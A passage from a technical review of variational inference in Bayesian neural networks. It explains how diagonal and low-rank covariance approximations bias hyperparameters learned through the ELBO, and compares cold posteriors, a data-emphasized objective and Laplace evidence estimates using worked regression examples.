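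Farquhar examined one chain at a time and fitted Gaussians to one mode, as in the small networks. In the recurrent network, most of the covariance matrices looked nearly diagonal. In the residual network, the early layers did too, but the middle and later layers showed more correlation. He suggests that the convolutions, the residual connections or the network's depth could be responsible, or that the correlations could be estimation errors. He examined only correlations within layers of at most 1,000 weights, using 150 to 400 samples per chain.

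These samples can rule out strong correlations between most pairs of weights, but not the weak correlations that matter in a large model. With 150 independent samples, chance produces correlations of about 0.08, positive or negative, which is roughly 80 times as large as the ones the diagonal approximation left out in the regression with 1,024 weights. A covariance matrix can therefore look diagonal in a plot even when a diagonal approximation gives badly wrong error bars. A direct test would compare the predictive variance of the diagonal approximation with that of the HMC samples at each input, as Foong and colleagues did for small networks. Farquhar's analysis of larger networks compares only the weights.

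## What happens when hyperparameters are learned through the ELBO?

With fixed hyperparameters, restricting the covariance of a linear model distorts its error bars but doesn't change its average prediction. If the hyperparameters are learned through the ELBO, the restriction distorts the average prediction too. Too much predictive variance on the training data makes the noise estimate too high and the model underfit, while too little has the opposite effect.

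Learning hyperparameters through the ELBO can save a lot of training time. In *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, Harvey and colleagues timed a grid search over the learning rate and two regularisation strengths for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. It took 144 runs of 37 minutes each, or 88 hours. Learning the regularisation strengths during training would leave only the learning rate to search over.

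### How the predictive variance enters the updates

The theory comes from *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*, where Harvey and colleagues study linear regression in the form

y = σ_f Xw + ε

Each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the noise ε has variance σ_n². The signal amplitude σ_f does the job that the prior standard deviation did in earlier sections, since doubling either one doubles the size of the functions the model expects. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the expected squared signal under the prior divided by the expected squared noise:

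SNR = σ_f² tr(XᵀX) / (N σ_n²)

If every input has length one, tr(XᵀX) equals N and the SNR is simply ρ = σ_f²/σ_n².

The ELBO rewards a small squared error, averaged over the approximate posterior q. This average has two parts:

E_q ‖y − σ_f Xw‖² = ‖y − σ_f Xm‖² + σ_f² T,  T = tr(XᵀXS)

The first is the error of the average prediction. The second is the total predictive variance on the training set. Setting the derivatives of the ELBO to zero gives the best value of each hyperparameter when everything else is held fixed:

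σ_n² ← (1/N) [ ‖y − σ_f Xm‖² + σ_f² T ]

σ_f ← yᵀXm / ( ‖Xm‖² + T )

Software alternates between these updates and the updates of m and S, and no step can lower the ELBO. T counts as noise in the first formula and shrinks the signal in the second. Without T, the second formula would be the ordinary least-squares coefficient for predicting y from Xm, and a larger T pulls that coefficient towards zero.

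Diagonal and low-rank plus diagonal covariances make T too large, as an earlier section showed, which pushes σ_n² up and σ_f down. A pure low-rank covariance with a small enough fixed diagonal makes T too small, which pushes σ_n² down and σ_f up. Harvey and colleagues prove this for one round of updates, compared with a round that starts from the same point but uses the exact covariance.

### The noise estimate in the 1,024-weight example

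The earlier example had 1,024 weights. All the data lay along one direction and raised the precision there from 1 to 100. Suppose the data are 20 identical inputs of length one and σ_f is 1. A precision of 100 then requires 20/σ_n² = 99, so the true noise variance is 0.202 and the true SNR is 4.95. Suppose also that the targets have exactly the average size and spread expected under these values.

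When the noise update starts from the true hyperparameters, the squared error of the average prediction contributes 0.95 times the true noise variance. The exact posterior has a predictive variance of 0.01 at each input, which contributes another 0.05 times the true noise variance. The sum equals the true noise variance, so the estimate does not change. The diagonal approximation has a predictive variance of 0.91, which contributes 4.5 times the true noise variance and raises the estimate to almost 5.5 times the correct value in a single update.

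| | Noise variance | Signal variance, σ_f² | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.20 | 1.00 | 4.95 |
| Diagonal, after one round | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Diagonal, at the optimum | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The noise estimate comes back down in later rounds because σ_f², which multiplies T in the update, has fallen. At the optimum, the noise variance is only 1.6 times too large, but the signal variance is nine times too small and the SNR is 14 times too low. The average prediction at the training inputs is 87% of the mean target, compared with 99% for the exact method.

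### Why the bias keeps its sign at the optimum

A theorem about one round of updates doesn't by itself say where many rounds will end. The evidence gap settles the question. In the present notation it is

½ [ tr(ΛS) − log det S − log det Λ − P ],  Λ = ρXᵀX + I

so it depends on the hyperparameters only through ρ. Because S is already at its best value, a small change in S has no first-order effect on the gap, and only the direct effect of Λ remains:

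d(gap)/dρ = ½ [ tr(XᵀXS) − tr(XᵀXΣ) ]

The slope of the gap between the log evidence and the ELBO is half the error in the total training-set variance, measured before multiplying by σ_f². If the approximation overstates that variance at every ρ, as diagonal and low-rank plus diagonal covariances do, the gap widens as the SNR rises. At any SNR above the one that maximises the evidence, the log evidence is no higher than at its maximum and the gap is at least as wide, so the ELBO cannot be higher either. The ELBO must therefore peak at or below the SNR that maximises the evidence.

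If a pure low-rank covariance has a small enough fixed diagonal, the slope is negative and the ELBO peaks at or above the correct SNR. In the example, with ten columns and a fixed diagonal of 10⁻⁶, the learned SNR is about 510, which is about 100 times the correct value.

### From the SNR to the fit

A lower SNR always means a larger error on the training data. To prove this, Harvey and colleagues substitute the formula for m into the training residual, which simplifies to

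y − σ_f Xm = (I + ρXXᵀ)⁻¹ y

Let u₁, …, u_N be the eigenvectors of XXᵀ and λ₁, …, λ_N its eigenvalues, none of which is negative. The squared error is then

‖y − σ_f Xm‖² = Σᵢ (uᵢᵀy)² / (1 + ρλᵢ)²

Raising ρ leaves the numerators alone and increases every denominator with a positive λᵢ, so the error falls. Lowering ρ does the reverse.

Harvey and colleagues call a model underfit if its training error is higher than it would be with hyperparameters chosen by maximizing the evidence, and overfit if it is lower. Their theorem does not cover test error. In the example, the training error rises only from 0.192 to 0.208, because nearly all of the error is noise that no hyperparameter setting could fit. The rise can be larger when the data inform many directions, because there is more signal that the model can fail to fit.

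Margossian and Saul proved in 2025 that variational inference recovers the exact mean of any posterior with a certain symmetry, which includes every Gaussian, even if q ignores all the correlations. But their theorem takes the posterior as fixed. Learning the hyperparameters changes the posterior, so m ends up as the exact mean of the wrong one.

### An experiment with a known answer

Harvey and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data. They drew 20 inputs from a standard normal distribution and generated the targets from a Gaussian process with signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, so the true SNR was about 100. The regression used 1,024 random Fourier features, which are cosines of the input with random frequencies and offsets. With enough features, linear regression closely approximates the Gaussian process. They ran 1,000 rounds of updates for each form of covariance and repeated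 the rank experiment on 500 datasets.

Every run started at the true hyperparameters, but the diagonal and low-rank plus diagonal forms still moved to an SNR that was too low, and the pure low-rank form moved to one that was too high. The bias disappeared only as the rank approached 1,024. At rank 512, the low-rank plus diagonal model still had wide error bars near the training points and a clearly higher training error than the exact method, while the pure low-rank model visibly fit the noise. The exact method came out slightly above the true SNR on the plotted dataset, which is unsurprising with 20 points.

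In the regression with one informed direction, adding columns helps only slowly. The table gives the SNR at the optimum for the narrower low-rank plus diagonal form that Harvey and colleagues analyse.

| Columns | Learned SNR (true value 4.95) |
|---|---|
| 0 (diagonal) | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 512 | 0.56 |
| 922 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 |
| 1,023 | 4.95 |

Using ten columns in the low-rank part of the covariance, a typical number in practice, makes no visible difference to the bias. A single column in the precision matrix would remove the bias because it matches this posterior exactly.

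### Learning the prior variance as well

So far the prior variance has stayed at 1. If it is a free number τ, its update is

τ ← ( tr(S) + ‖m‖² ) / P

A diagonal covariance understates tr(S), the total variance of the weights, so this update makes τ too small. The fit now depends on the ratio σ_f²τ/σ_n². Harvey and colleagues' conclusion that learning τ reinforces the underestimate holds for a single update, but at the optimum learning τ makes no difference. Only the product σ_f²τ matters, because halving τ, doubling σ_f² and rescaling q to match leaves the ELBO unchanged.

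The rescaling argument fails for a pure low-rank covariance because the small diagonal ε cannot scale with the weights. Harvey and colleagues found that learning τ drove it down towards ε, which stopped this form from overestimating the SNR. A variance of ε, negligible relative to a prior variance of 1, is ample when the prior variance is also ε. The approximation then has, in effect, an adjustable diagonal, for which the slope argument predicts an SNR that is too low. Learning τ therefore probably replaces overfitting with some underfitting.

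### Reports from neural networks

In 2015, before the theory was developed, *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* gave the first clear report that learning the prior's parameters through the ELBO was not useful and gave worse results, though it included no figures. The paper instead fixed the prior during training and chose its parameters by cross-validation where possible.

They blamed the training process. A prior has few parameters and the posterior has many, so the prior adapts first. It fits the poor weights at the start of training, and the ELBO then penalises any move away from them. If this were the whole explanation, a better starting point or a prior that adapts more slowly would solve the problem. But in the regression experiment above, the updates started at the right answer and moved away from it, so the objective caused the problem there.

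Harvey and colleagues found the same in a large network. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with an isotropic covariance and prior variances learned through the ELBO, and test accuracy was 28.6%. During training, the divergence from the prior shrank towards zero while the fit to the data barely improved. The same architecture reached 87.3% under a reweighted objective, described in the next section. The ELBO was lower for that more accurate solution across a range of prior variances, so a better optimiser would not have helped.

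Their analysis of linear regression gives a reason. With a prior variance of 1, the best isotropic variance is

s² = 1 / (1 + N × SNR / P)

If P grows while N and the SNR stay fixed, s² approaches 1. For a linear model as large as ResNet-50, with 25.6 million weights, 1,000 examples and an SNR of 100, s² is 0.996, so the approximate posterior is almost as wide as the prior. Weights drawn from it predict badly, and maximizing the ELBO can avoid the resulting penalty only by reducing the signal or raising the noise. A classifier has no noise variance, so the only option is to reduce the prior variance.

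### When the ELBO selects well

How large this bias can be depends largely on the number of weights per training example. For the diagonal, isotropic and low-rank plus diagonal forms, the formula derived earlier implies that the average predictive variance on the training data is at most P/N times the current noise variance, so it adds at most that much to the noise update. With 100 weights and 10,000 examples, this limit is 1% of the noise variance. In an experiment by Harvey and colleagues with 100 features, the diagonal estimate of the SNR approached the correct value as N rose to 10,000. With 1,024 weights and 20 examples, the limit is 51 times the noise variance, which is too large to prevent the bias.

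The most encouraging results come from small networks. Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained networks with one hidden layer and a diagonal covariance on nine regression datasets. They learned a separate prior variance for each weight matrix. For a matrix of n weights with means mᵢ and variances sᵢ, their update is

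prior variance ← ( Σᵢ (mᵢ² + sᵢ) + 20 ) / (n + 4)

This is the update for τ with two constants added, which come from a broad distribution placed over the prior variance. The learned priors matched or beat the best manually chosen one on test log-likelihood.

These results are compatible with the failures above. Judging by their layer sizes, the networks had between about 350 and 1,200 weights, at most two per training example. The constant in the numerator also prevents a collapse by keeping the prior variance of a 100-weight matrix above 0.19. The manual search tried only one variance shared by all the matrices, so the learned priors had an advantage unrelated to how well the ELBO selects hyperparameters.

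Wu and colleagues also warn against giving the prior too much freedom. If every weight had its own learned prior mean and variance, the prior could match q exactly. The divergence between them would then always be zero, and training would reduce to maximum likelihood with no protection against overfitting.

The theoretical guarantees likewise apply when there is plenty of data per weight. *Bayesian Model Selection via Mean-Field Variational Approximation* (2023) shows that for large N the ELBO of a mean-field approximation stays within a constant of −½ BIC, where BIC is the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalises each parameter by log N. The two criteria therefore choose the same model once the best BIC is ahead of the next by a margin of order log N. The reason can be seen in linear regression, where the gap for a diagonal covariance is ½(Σ_r log Λ_rr − log det Λ).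 If the data inform every direction, the whole precision matrix Λ eventually grows in proportion to ρN. That factor cancels between the two terms, so the gap approaches a constant that does not depend on the SNR.

*Consistency of ELBO maximization for model selection* (Chérief-Abdellatif, 2018) proves a more general result for independent, identically distributed data and a countable list of candidate models. If one of the models is true, the approximation selected by the ELBO converges to the true distribution of the data at essentially the rate it would achieve if the right model were known in advance. A second theorem covers the case where every candidate is wrong.

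The guarantee does not cover the ordinary ELBO, because it requires raising the likelihood to a power strictly below 1, and the bound becomes infinite as the power approaches 1. It ensures a good estimate of the distribution, but the selected model may still be the wrong one. The rate also depends on how far q must move from the prior to describe the data. For a model that explains d-dimensional data by K underlying factors, the bound is of order dK log(dN)/N, which is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, times a logarithm. A bound of this kind is too loose to be useful for a network with thousands of weights per example.

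### Sparse Gaussian processes and time series

Harvey and colleagues conjecture that their overfitting result extends to sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise a large dataset by the function's values at M chosen inputs, called inducing inputs. They compare this restriction to a pure low-rank covariance and cite Michalis Titsias, who introduced the variational version in 2009, for evidence that it overfits. According to *Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020), however, Titsias credited an extra regularising term in the variational objective with making hyperparameter estimates more robust.

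*Understanding Probabilistic Sparse Gaussian Process Approximations* (Bauer, van der Wilk and Rasmussen, 2016) shows that the variational bound tends to overestimate the noise variance. With N training points, the M inducing inputs can explain the targets in only M directions, so the model treats whatever lies in the other N − M as noise. The regularising term is the total variance left at the training inputs once the function values at the inducing inputs are known, divided by 2σ_n². A larger noise estimate reduces this term, which adds to the bias.

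This fits the slope argument better than the conjecture does. Unlike a pure low-rank covariance, a sparse Gaussian process keeps the prior's variance wherever the inducing inputs carry no information, so it tends to have too much variance on the training data. It resembles a low-rank precision in this respect, which may be why a few inducing inputs can be enough. With eight inducing inputs and 100 data points, Bauer and colleagues matched the exact predictions almost perfectly.

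A richer approximation does not always reduce the bias, however. Turner and Sahani analysed the same alternating scheme in simple time series models and found systematic errors in the parameters it learns. A mean-field approximation sometimes gave less biased parameters than a more structured one, because the bias depends on how quickly the gap changes with the parameter rather than on how large the gap is. A crude approximation can leave the peak of the ELBO in the right place if its gap is nearly constant, while a better approximation can move the peak if its smaller gap changes quickly.

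## Can a temperature or a reweighted objective repair the errors?

Scaling a diagonal covariance with a temperature can correct its error bars near the training data or away from the data, but not both. Giving the data more weight in the ELBO can greatly improve the hyperparameters learned by a large network, but it leaves too little uncertainty away from the data.

### Cold and tempered posteriors

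One can apply a temperature T to the whole posterior or to the likelihood alone. Up to a constant, the two results are

cold: [ p(D | w) p(w) ]^(1/T)

tempered: p(D | w)^(1/T) p(w)

A cold posterior and a tempered likelihood both count each training example 1/T times, so T = 1/10 acts like ten copies of the dataset. The cold posterior also sharpens the prior. When T is above 1, the cold posterior's formula gives a warm posterior, which is wider than the original.

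In linear regression, cooling divides the whole precision matrix Λ by T. The covariance becomes TΣ and the mean stays at μ. Tempering divides only the data term by T, so the precision becomes XᵀX/(Tσ²) + αI and the mean moves towards the least-squares fit as T falls.

In the two-weight regression from the first section, cooling the exact posterior to T = ½ halves the predictive variance everywhere, from 0.10 to 0.05 at (1, 1) and from 2 to 1 at (1, −1). Tempering, which counts the data twice, also reduces the variance at (1, 1) to about 0.05, but the variance at (1, −1) stays at 2 because there are no data in that direction. Tempering also raises the average prediction at (1, 1) from 95% of the mean target to 98%.

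Variational methods usually temper, because tempering only requires multiplying the KL term of the ELBO by T. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) lists published work with multipliers from 1/2 down to 10⁻⁵. Odgers and colleagues prefer cooling for correcting a diagonal approximation, since it multiplies S by T and leaves the average prediction unchanged. With a Gaussian prior, a cold posterior is a tempered one with a prior variance T times as large, so anyone who tunes both T and the prior variance can reach the same posteriors with either method.

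### Why one temperature cannot suit every input

As defined earlier, R(v) is the approximation's predictive variance in direction v divided by the exact predictive variance. Setting the temperature to T multiplies every R(v) by T, so the right temperature for direction v is 1/R(v). R(v) averages 1 over the eigenvectors of the exact posterior, so unless it equals 1 for all of them, the right temperature is below 1 for some directions and above 1 for others. In the two-weight regression, the right temperature is 0.52 at (1, 1) and 11 at (1, −1).

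Odgers and colleagues tested this on synthetic regressions in which all the training inputs lay along one direction, averaging the test NLL over 10,000 repetitions. For test inputs along that direction, the best temperature was below 1, and much lower with 1,024 weights than with two. For inputs perpendicular to it, the best temperature was above 1 with two weights but about 1 with 1,024, where the diagonal variance is already close to the prior variance.

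They also found that cooling too much did less harm on in-distribution inputs than cooling too little. The regression with 1,024 weights from the earlier sections shows why. With a noise variance of 0.01, leaving T at 1 raises the expected NLL along the data by 1.4, while removing the predictive variance raises it by only 0.15.

However, cooling can make predictions much worse away from the data. A temperature of 0.011 gives the correct variance along the data and lowers the expected NLL there by 1.4 nats. For a perpendicular input of the same length, it gives a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, which raises the expected NLL by about 23 nats. Cooling therefore improves the average score only if fewer than about 6% of test inputs lie in such perpendicular directions.

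The team repeated the comparison on real regression datasets from the UCI repository, using 500 fixed bell-shaped features so that the exact posterior was still available. They sorted each dataset by one input feature and set aside one end as the out-of-distribution test set. For each of 15 random splits of the rest, they searched 100 temperatures for the one that brought the diagonal approximation's predictions closest to the exact ones. By every measure of closeness, the best temperature was below 1 for the training and in-distribution test inputs. It was always higher for the out-of-distribution inputs, and often above 1. These experiments measure agreement with the exact posterior, so they isolate the effect of the approximation, but they do not show which temperature gives the best predictions of the real targets.

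### Other explanations of the cold posterior effect

Neural networks often predict better with T below 1. Researchers noticed this long before anyone traced part of the effect to diagonal covariances, and Wenzel and colleagues named it the cold posterior effect. They drew weights by Monte Carlo sampling, with no Gaussian approximation, for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of an ordinary trained network. They were clearly better below T = 1/10 and still better at T = 10⁻⁴. A restricted covariance cannot explain this result, because the method did not use one.

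Several other explanations are available:

- **Label noise.** Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors assume far noisier labels than those in benchmarks such as CIFAR, and that a low temperature corrects for this.
- **Data augmentation.** *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* attributes most of the effect to training on altered copies of each image, and finds that cold posteriors are unnecessary for near-optimal performance.
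- **The prior.** Work by Vincent Fortuin and others in 2022 found that priors better suited to a network's architecture change the strength of the effect.
- **Underfitting.** A 2024 paper by Yijie Zhang and others treats the effect as a sign that the original posterior underfits.

In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) compared how much the prior and the approximation influence the cold posterior effect. They trained image classifiers on three datasets with four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, without data augmentation. The strength of the effect depended heavily on the inference method and little on the prior. It was pronounced for the two methods with a diagonal variational covariance, Bayes by Backprop and IVON.

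This supports Odgers and colleagues' account only indirectly, because the methods differ in more than their covariances. Cheng and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature on validation data. If the validation data resemble the training data, the selected temperature will suit in-distribution inputs but may make the model overconfident on other inputs.

Lower temperatures can also help when a model collects its own data. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that they were associated with higher scores for agents learning to play MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. This is more surprising than the classification results because these agents use their uncertainty to decide what to try.

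### The data-emphasized ELBO

Choosing a temperature requires validation data, which learning through the ELBO was meant to avoid. In their work on hyperparameter learning, Harvey and colleagues instead fix the weight on the data by a formula. Their data-emphasized ELBO is

J = κ E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL( q ‖ p(w) ),  κ = P/N

For fixed hyperparameters, maximising J approximates a tempered posterior with T = N/P. J was designed for models with many more weights than examples and an isotropic covariance s²I.

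Their justification comes from linear regression with a prior variance of 1. The part of J that depends on s² is

−½ [ κ N × SNR × s² + P s² − P log s² ]

and it is largest at

s² = 1 / (1 + κ N × SNR / P)

With κ = 1, this is the previous section's formula, and the collapse to the prior as P grows is their first lemma. Their second lemma is that κ = P/N prevents this, because the factors of P and N cancel and leave s² = 1/(1 + SNR) however large the model is. In the previous section's example of a linear model as large as ResNet-50, s² falls from 0.996 to 0.0099.

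The second lemma shows that s² stays below the prior variance, but it doesn't show that s² is correct. N also cancels, so s² no longer shrinks as data accumulate if the SNR stays the same. The data always count as P examples in total, whether the dataset has a hundred or fifty thousand.

### Results on image and text classifiers

The clearest success is the previous section's ResNet-50, whose test accuracy rose from 28.6% to 87.3%. Harvey and colleagues also compared it with ordinary training, with regularisation chosen by a grid search on validation data. The table gives ResNet-50's results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training sets of each size, with a prior centred on the pretrained weights.

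| Training images | Accuracy, grid search | Accuracy, new objective | NLL, grid search | NLL, new objective | ECE, ELBO | ECE, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.94 | 1.01 | 0.249 | 0.117 |
| 1,000 | 88.7% | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.261 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 95.4% | 95.1% | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.435 | 0.033 |
| 50,000 | 97.3% | 96.8% | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.023 | 0.018 |

The new objective nearly matched the accuracy of grid search, but its NLL was worse at every size. On two other image datasets, one of flowers and one of pets, its NLL was worse in three of four comparisons. With BERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify news articles, its accuracy was one to three percentage points higher than that of grid search at every training size.

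The prior also matters. With a prior centred on zero instead of the pretrained weights, the new objective reached 92.9% accuracy on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 97.0% for grid search, so it made more than twice as many errors. These accuracies are weak evidence about the learned covariance, because predictions from the mean weights alone were about as accurate as averages over ten samples.

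The new objective needed four runs of 33 minutes to choose a learning rate, or 2.2 hours in total, compared with 88 hours for the grid search described in the previous section. The ratio depends on the size of the grid. An earlier version of the work, *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2024), put the grid search for the same kind of prior at 16 hours, using the range that its inventors had recommended.

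### What the extra weight does

A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so the new objective counts each image about 500 times when there are 50,000 images and about 25,000 times when there are 1,000, although the copies contain no new information. The objective is a lower bound on log ∫ p(D | w)^κ p(w) dw, the log evidence for κ copies of the dataset, which may favour different hyperparameters from the evidence for the real dataset.

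In general, J is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence of the real data. The 2024 version points out that the bound still holds for class labels, because the log-probability of a label is never positive, so multiplying it by κ > 1 can only lower the objective. This argument fails for continuous targets, because a probability density can exceed 1 and its log can then be positive. For example, a Gaussian density with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 peaks at about 4.

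Even for labels, the bound is very loose. If 1,000 images have an average log-likelihood of −0.1 and κ is 25,000, J is about 2.5 million nats below the ordinary ELBO for the same q. Harvey and colleagues argue that the looseness matters less than which hyperparameters the objective favours.

As the extra weight κ increases, the penalty for departing from the prior becomes negligible. Harvey and colleagues found that values of κ far above P/N removed the protection against overfitting.

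We can apply κ = P/N to the regression with 1,024 weights and 20 identical inputs to see its effect when the hyperparameters are also learned. All the weights have the same best variance, so the best diagonal covariance is isotropic. Multiplying a Gaussian log-likelihood by κ has the same effect on the posterior as dividing the noise variance by κ, so the average prediction depends on an effective SNR equal to κ times the learned SNR. The predictive variances in the table include the learned signal variance.

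| | Exact | ELBO | New objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective SNR | 4.95 | 0.35 | 3.6 |
| Noise variance | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Average prediction, as a share of the mean target | 99% | 87% | 99% |
| Predictive variance along the data | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.014 |
| Predictive variance across the data | 1 | 0.11 | 0.014 |

The new objective almost completely repairs the average prediction and the noise estimate. It makes the variance nearly right along the data, but more than 70 times too small in the perpendicular directions, compared with nine times under the ELBO. Harvey and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fitted 20 noisy points from a sine curve with 1,024 features. Their method matched the exact error bars well near the points but was too confident far from them, a weakness they acknowledge. An isotropic covariance has only one variance to adjust, so it can't be right in every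 direction.

### How much weight is enough?

In the example, the diagonal approximation overstates the variance along the data by a factor of 91, so κ would have to be 91 instead of 51 to recover the correct effective SNR. The required correction varies between datasets. In the earlier table for 1,024 weights, the factor was 9 with 100 informed directions and 2 with 512. The formula P/N depends on the number of examples, but not on the number of directions they inform.

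The new objective can therefore correct too little. Suppose there are 1,000 identical inputs instead of 20, with enough extra noise to keep the precision along the data at 100. The diagonal approximation still overstates the variance in that direction by a factor of 91, but P/N is now only 1.02, so the new objective is almost the same as the ELBO. The effective SNR at the optimum is still about 11 times too low.

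Harvey and colleagues tested both kinds of temperature in their work on the SNR, using a low-rank plus diagonal covariance and the synthetic 20-point datasets described earlier. Tempering the likelihood changes the effective SNR directly. Cooling the likelihood and prior together leaves the model's signal-to-noise ratio unchanged, but it shrinks S, which reduces the excess predictive variance that had biased the hyperparameter updates. Either method could recover the correct SNR at a modest rank with a properly tuned temperature.

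However, the best temperature depended on the rank, and the researchers could identify it only because they had generated the data and knew the true SNR. On real data, the temperature would need tuning on a validation set, like a hyperparameter chosen by grid search.

### Collapsed and importance-weighted bounds

Another approach is to leave the data's weight at one and look for a better bound on the evidence. A collapsed bound treats the prior's mean and variance as unknowns with their own distribution. *Variational Inference on the Final-Layer Output of Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to solve for the best distribution over the prior's parameters, given q(w), and substitute it back into the objective, a procedure that Tomczak and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2021. The term "collapsed" is also used for sparse Gaussian processes. *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters*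 (2022) explains that the substitution there removes the variational distribution and leaves fewer quantities to optimise.

*On the Performance of Direct Loss Minimization for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) gives the resulting penalty. With the usual constants, a weight with mean m and variance s contributes

log(0.01 + 0.05m² + 0.5s) − ½ log s

in place of its share of the KL term. For a given m, the penalty is smallest at s = 0.02 + 0.1m², where it equals ½ log(0.02 + 0.1m²). A weight with mean 1 therefore costs only 0.9 nats more than a weight with mean 0. Under a fixed Gaussian prior with variance 0.02, the same difference would cost 25 nats. The collapsed penalty lets a few weights become large without requiring a wide prior for all of them.

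Wu and colleagues' method from the previous section, which learns a single best value for each prior variance, is a special case. But a collapsed bound does not restore the missing correlations. In linear regression with a diagonal covariance, the variances still affect the expected fit only through the diagonal entries of XᵀX, which contain no information about how the inputs vary together. Harvey and colleagues suggest collapsed bounds as a promising way to learn hyperparameters with less bias, but do not test them.

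An importance-weighted ELBO addresses the evidence gap more directly. It averages over M samples from q before taking the logarithm:

L_M = E[ log (1/M) Σᵢ p(D | wᵢ) p(wᵢ) / q(wᵢ) ]

With M = 1, this objective is the ordinary ELBO. If the ratio inside the sum is bounded, the objective approaches the log evidence as M grows, even if q has the wrong covariance.

Harvey and colleagues tested this bound with 50 samples on the ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 1,000 images, comparing the ELBO's solution with the more accurate one. The bound was only slightly above the ELBO and was still higher for the less accurate solution. Each sample requires another pass through the network for every image, and they consider 50 close to the practical limit. When they also reweighted the bound by multiplying the log-likelihood by P/N, it was higher for the more accurate solution.

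The number of samples needed depends on how many directions the data inform. With 1,024 weights and one informed direction, 50 samples remove nearly all of the 45-nat gap, because several of them are likely to fall close enough to the posterior in that direction. With 100 informed directions, the gap is 982 nats, and a sample would have to be close to the posterior in all 100 at once. The log ratio has a standard deviation of about 62 nats, so the best of 50 samples is typically no more than about 140 nats above the average. Most of the gap remains, and the bound can still favour the wrong hyperparameters.

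## Is the Laplace estimate of the evidence a safer guide to model choice?

In linear regression, the Laplace estimate with a diagonal covariance is no safer than the ELBO, because the two are the same function of the hyperparameters. In neural networks the two differ, and Laplace estimates that keep the correlations within each layer have chosen regularisation strengths well for image classifiers. They are less reliable for choosing between architectures, partly because even the exact evidence can be higher for a model that predicts new data worse.

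### Where the covariance enters

The first section gave the Laplace estimate of the log evidence as

log p(D) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) + log p(ŵ) + (P/2) log 2π − ½ log det Λ

In linear regression, ŵ is the posterior mean μ and the formula is exact. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (Fiedler and Lucia, 2023) gives the same expression for a network in which only the last layer has uncertain weights. The covariance structure affects only the final term. A diagonal Laplace estimate drops the off-diagonal entries of Λ, which turns log det Λ into Σ_r log Λ_rr.

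The best diagonal ELBO falls short of the log evidence by ½(Σ_r log Λ_rr − log det Λ), as shown earlier. Subtracting this gap from the exact formula gives

best diagonal ELBO = log p(D | μ) + log p(μ) + (P/2) log 2π − ½ Σ_r log Λ_rr

The diagonal Laplace estimate equals the ELBO at every setting of the hyperparameters, so both peak at the same setting. In the regression with 1,024 weights, maximizing the diagonal Laplace estimate therefore leads to an SNR of 0.35 instead of 4.95, as maximizing the ELBO did.

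Suppose every weight has prior variance 1/α, and let H be the part of Λ that comes from the data, so that Λ = H + αI. The constants then cancel:

log p(D) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (α/2)‖ŵ‖² − ½ log det(I + H/α)

The last term is a penalty of ½ log(1 + λ/α) for each eigenvalue λ of H. In directions where the data are uninformative, λ and the penalty are both close to zero, so spare weights do not lower the evidence by themselves. The diagonal version uses the diagonal entries of H instead of its eigenvalues, which makes the total penalty larger.

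### Curvature in a trained network

The second derivatives of a network's loss can have negative eigenvalues, for which the log-determinant may not exist. In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Alexander Immer, Matthias Bauer and their co-authors avoid this with two approximations to H. The generalized Gauss-Newton (GGN) matrix treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights:

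H = Σ_n J_nᵀ L_n J_n

J_n contains the derivatives of the outputs for example n with respect to the weights, and L_n contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. For regression with one output, the formula is the one for linear regression with J_n in place of the input x_n.

The empirical Fisher takes less compute than the GGN because it needs only one gradient per example, however many classes there are. It sums the outer products g_n g_nᵀ, where g_n is the gradient of the loss on example n. But these gradients become small once the network fits its training labels. If a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss has a curvature of 0.0099 with respect to the output, while the squared gradient is only 0.0001. The empirical Fisher can therefore understate both the curvature and the penalty that depends on it. The equality with the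 diagonal ELBO holds for the GGN but not for the empirical Fisher.

Both matrices are too large to handle in full for an ordinary image classifier. With 50,000 images and ten classes, even the cheaper way of computing the full GGN determinant involves a matrix with 500,000 rows. The alternatives are a diagonal or a Kronecker-factored matrix for each layer. The Kronecker version approximates a layer's H by a product of two small matrices with eigenvalues q_i and w_j, so that

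log det Λ ≈ Σ_layers Σ_ij log(q_i w_j + α)

where each layer can have its own α. A common shortcut called damping adds √α to each small matrix separately, which distorts the result. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, damping lowered the accuracy of the selected model from 80.5% to 76.4%.

Laplace's method also assumes that ŵ is at a peak of the posterior. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) shows that this assumption is poorly suited to stochastic training and normalisation layers. A normalisation layer rescales its inputs, so halving all the weights before it leaves the predictions unchanged. Shrinking those weights therefore always lowers the weight decay penalty, so the posterior has no peak at which to centre the Gaussian.

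### Learning the prior during training

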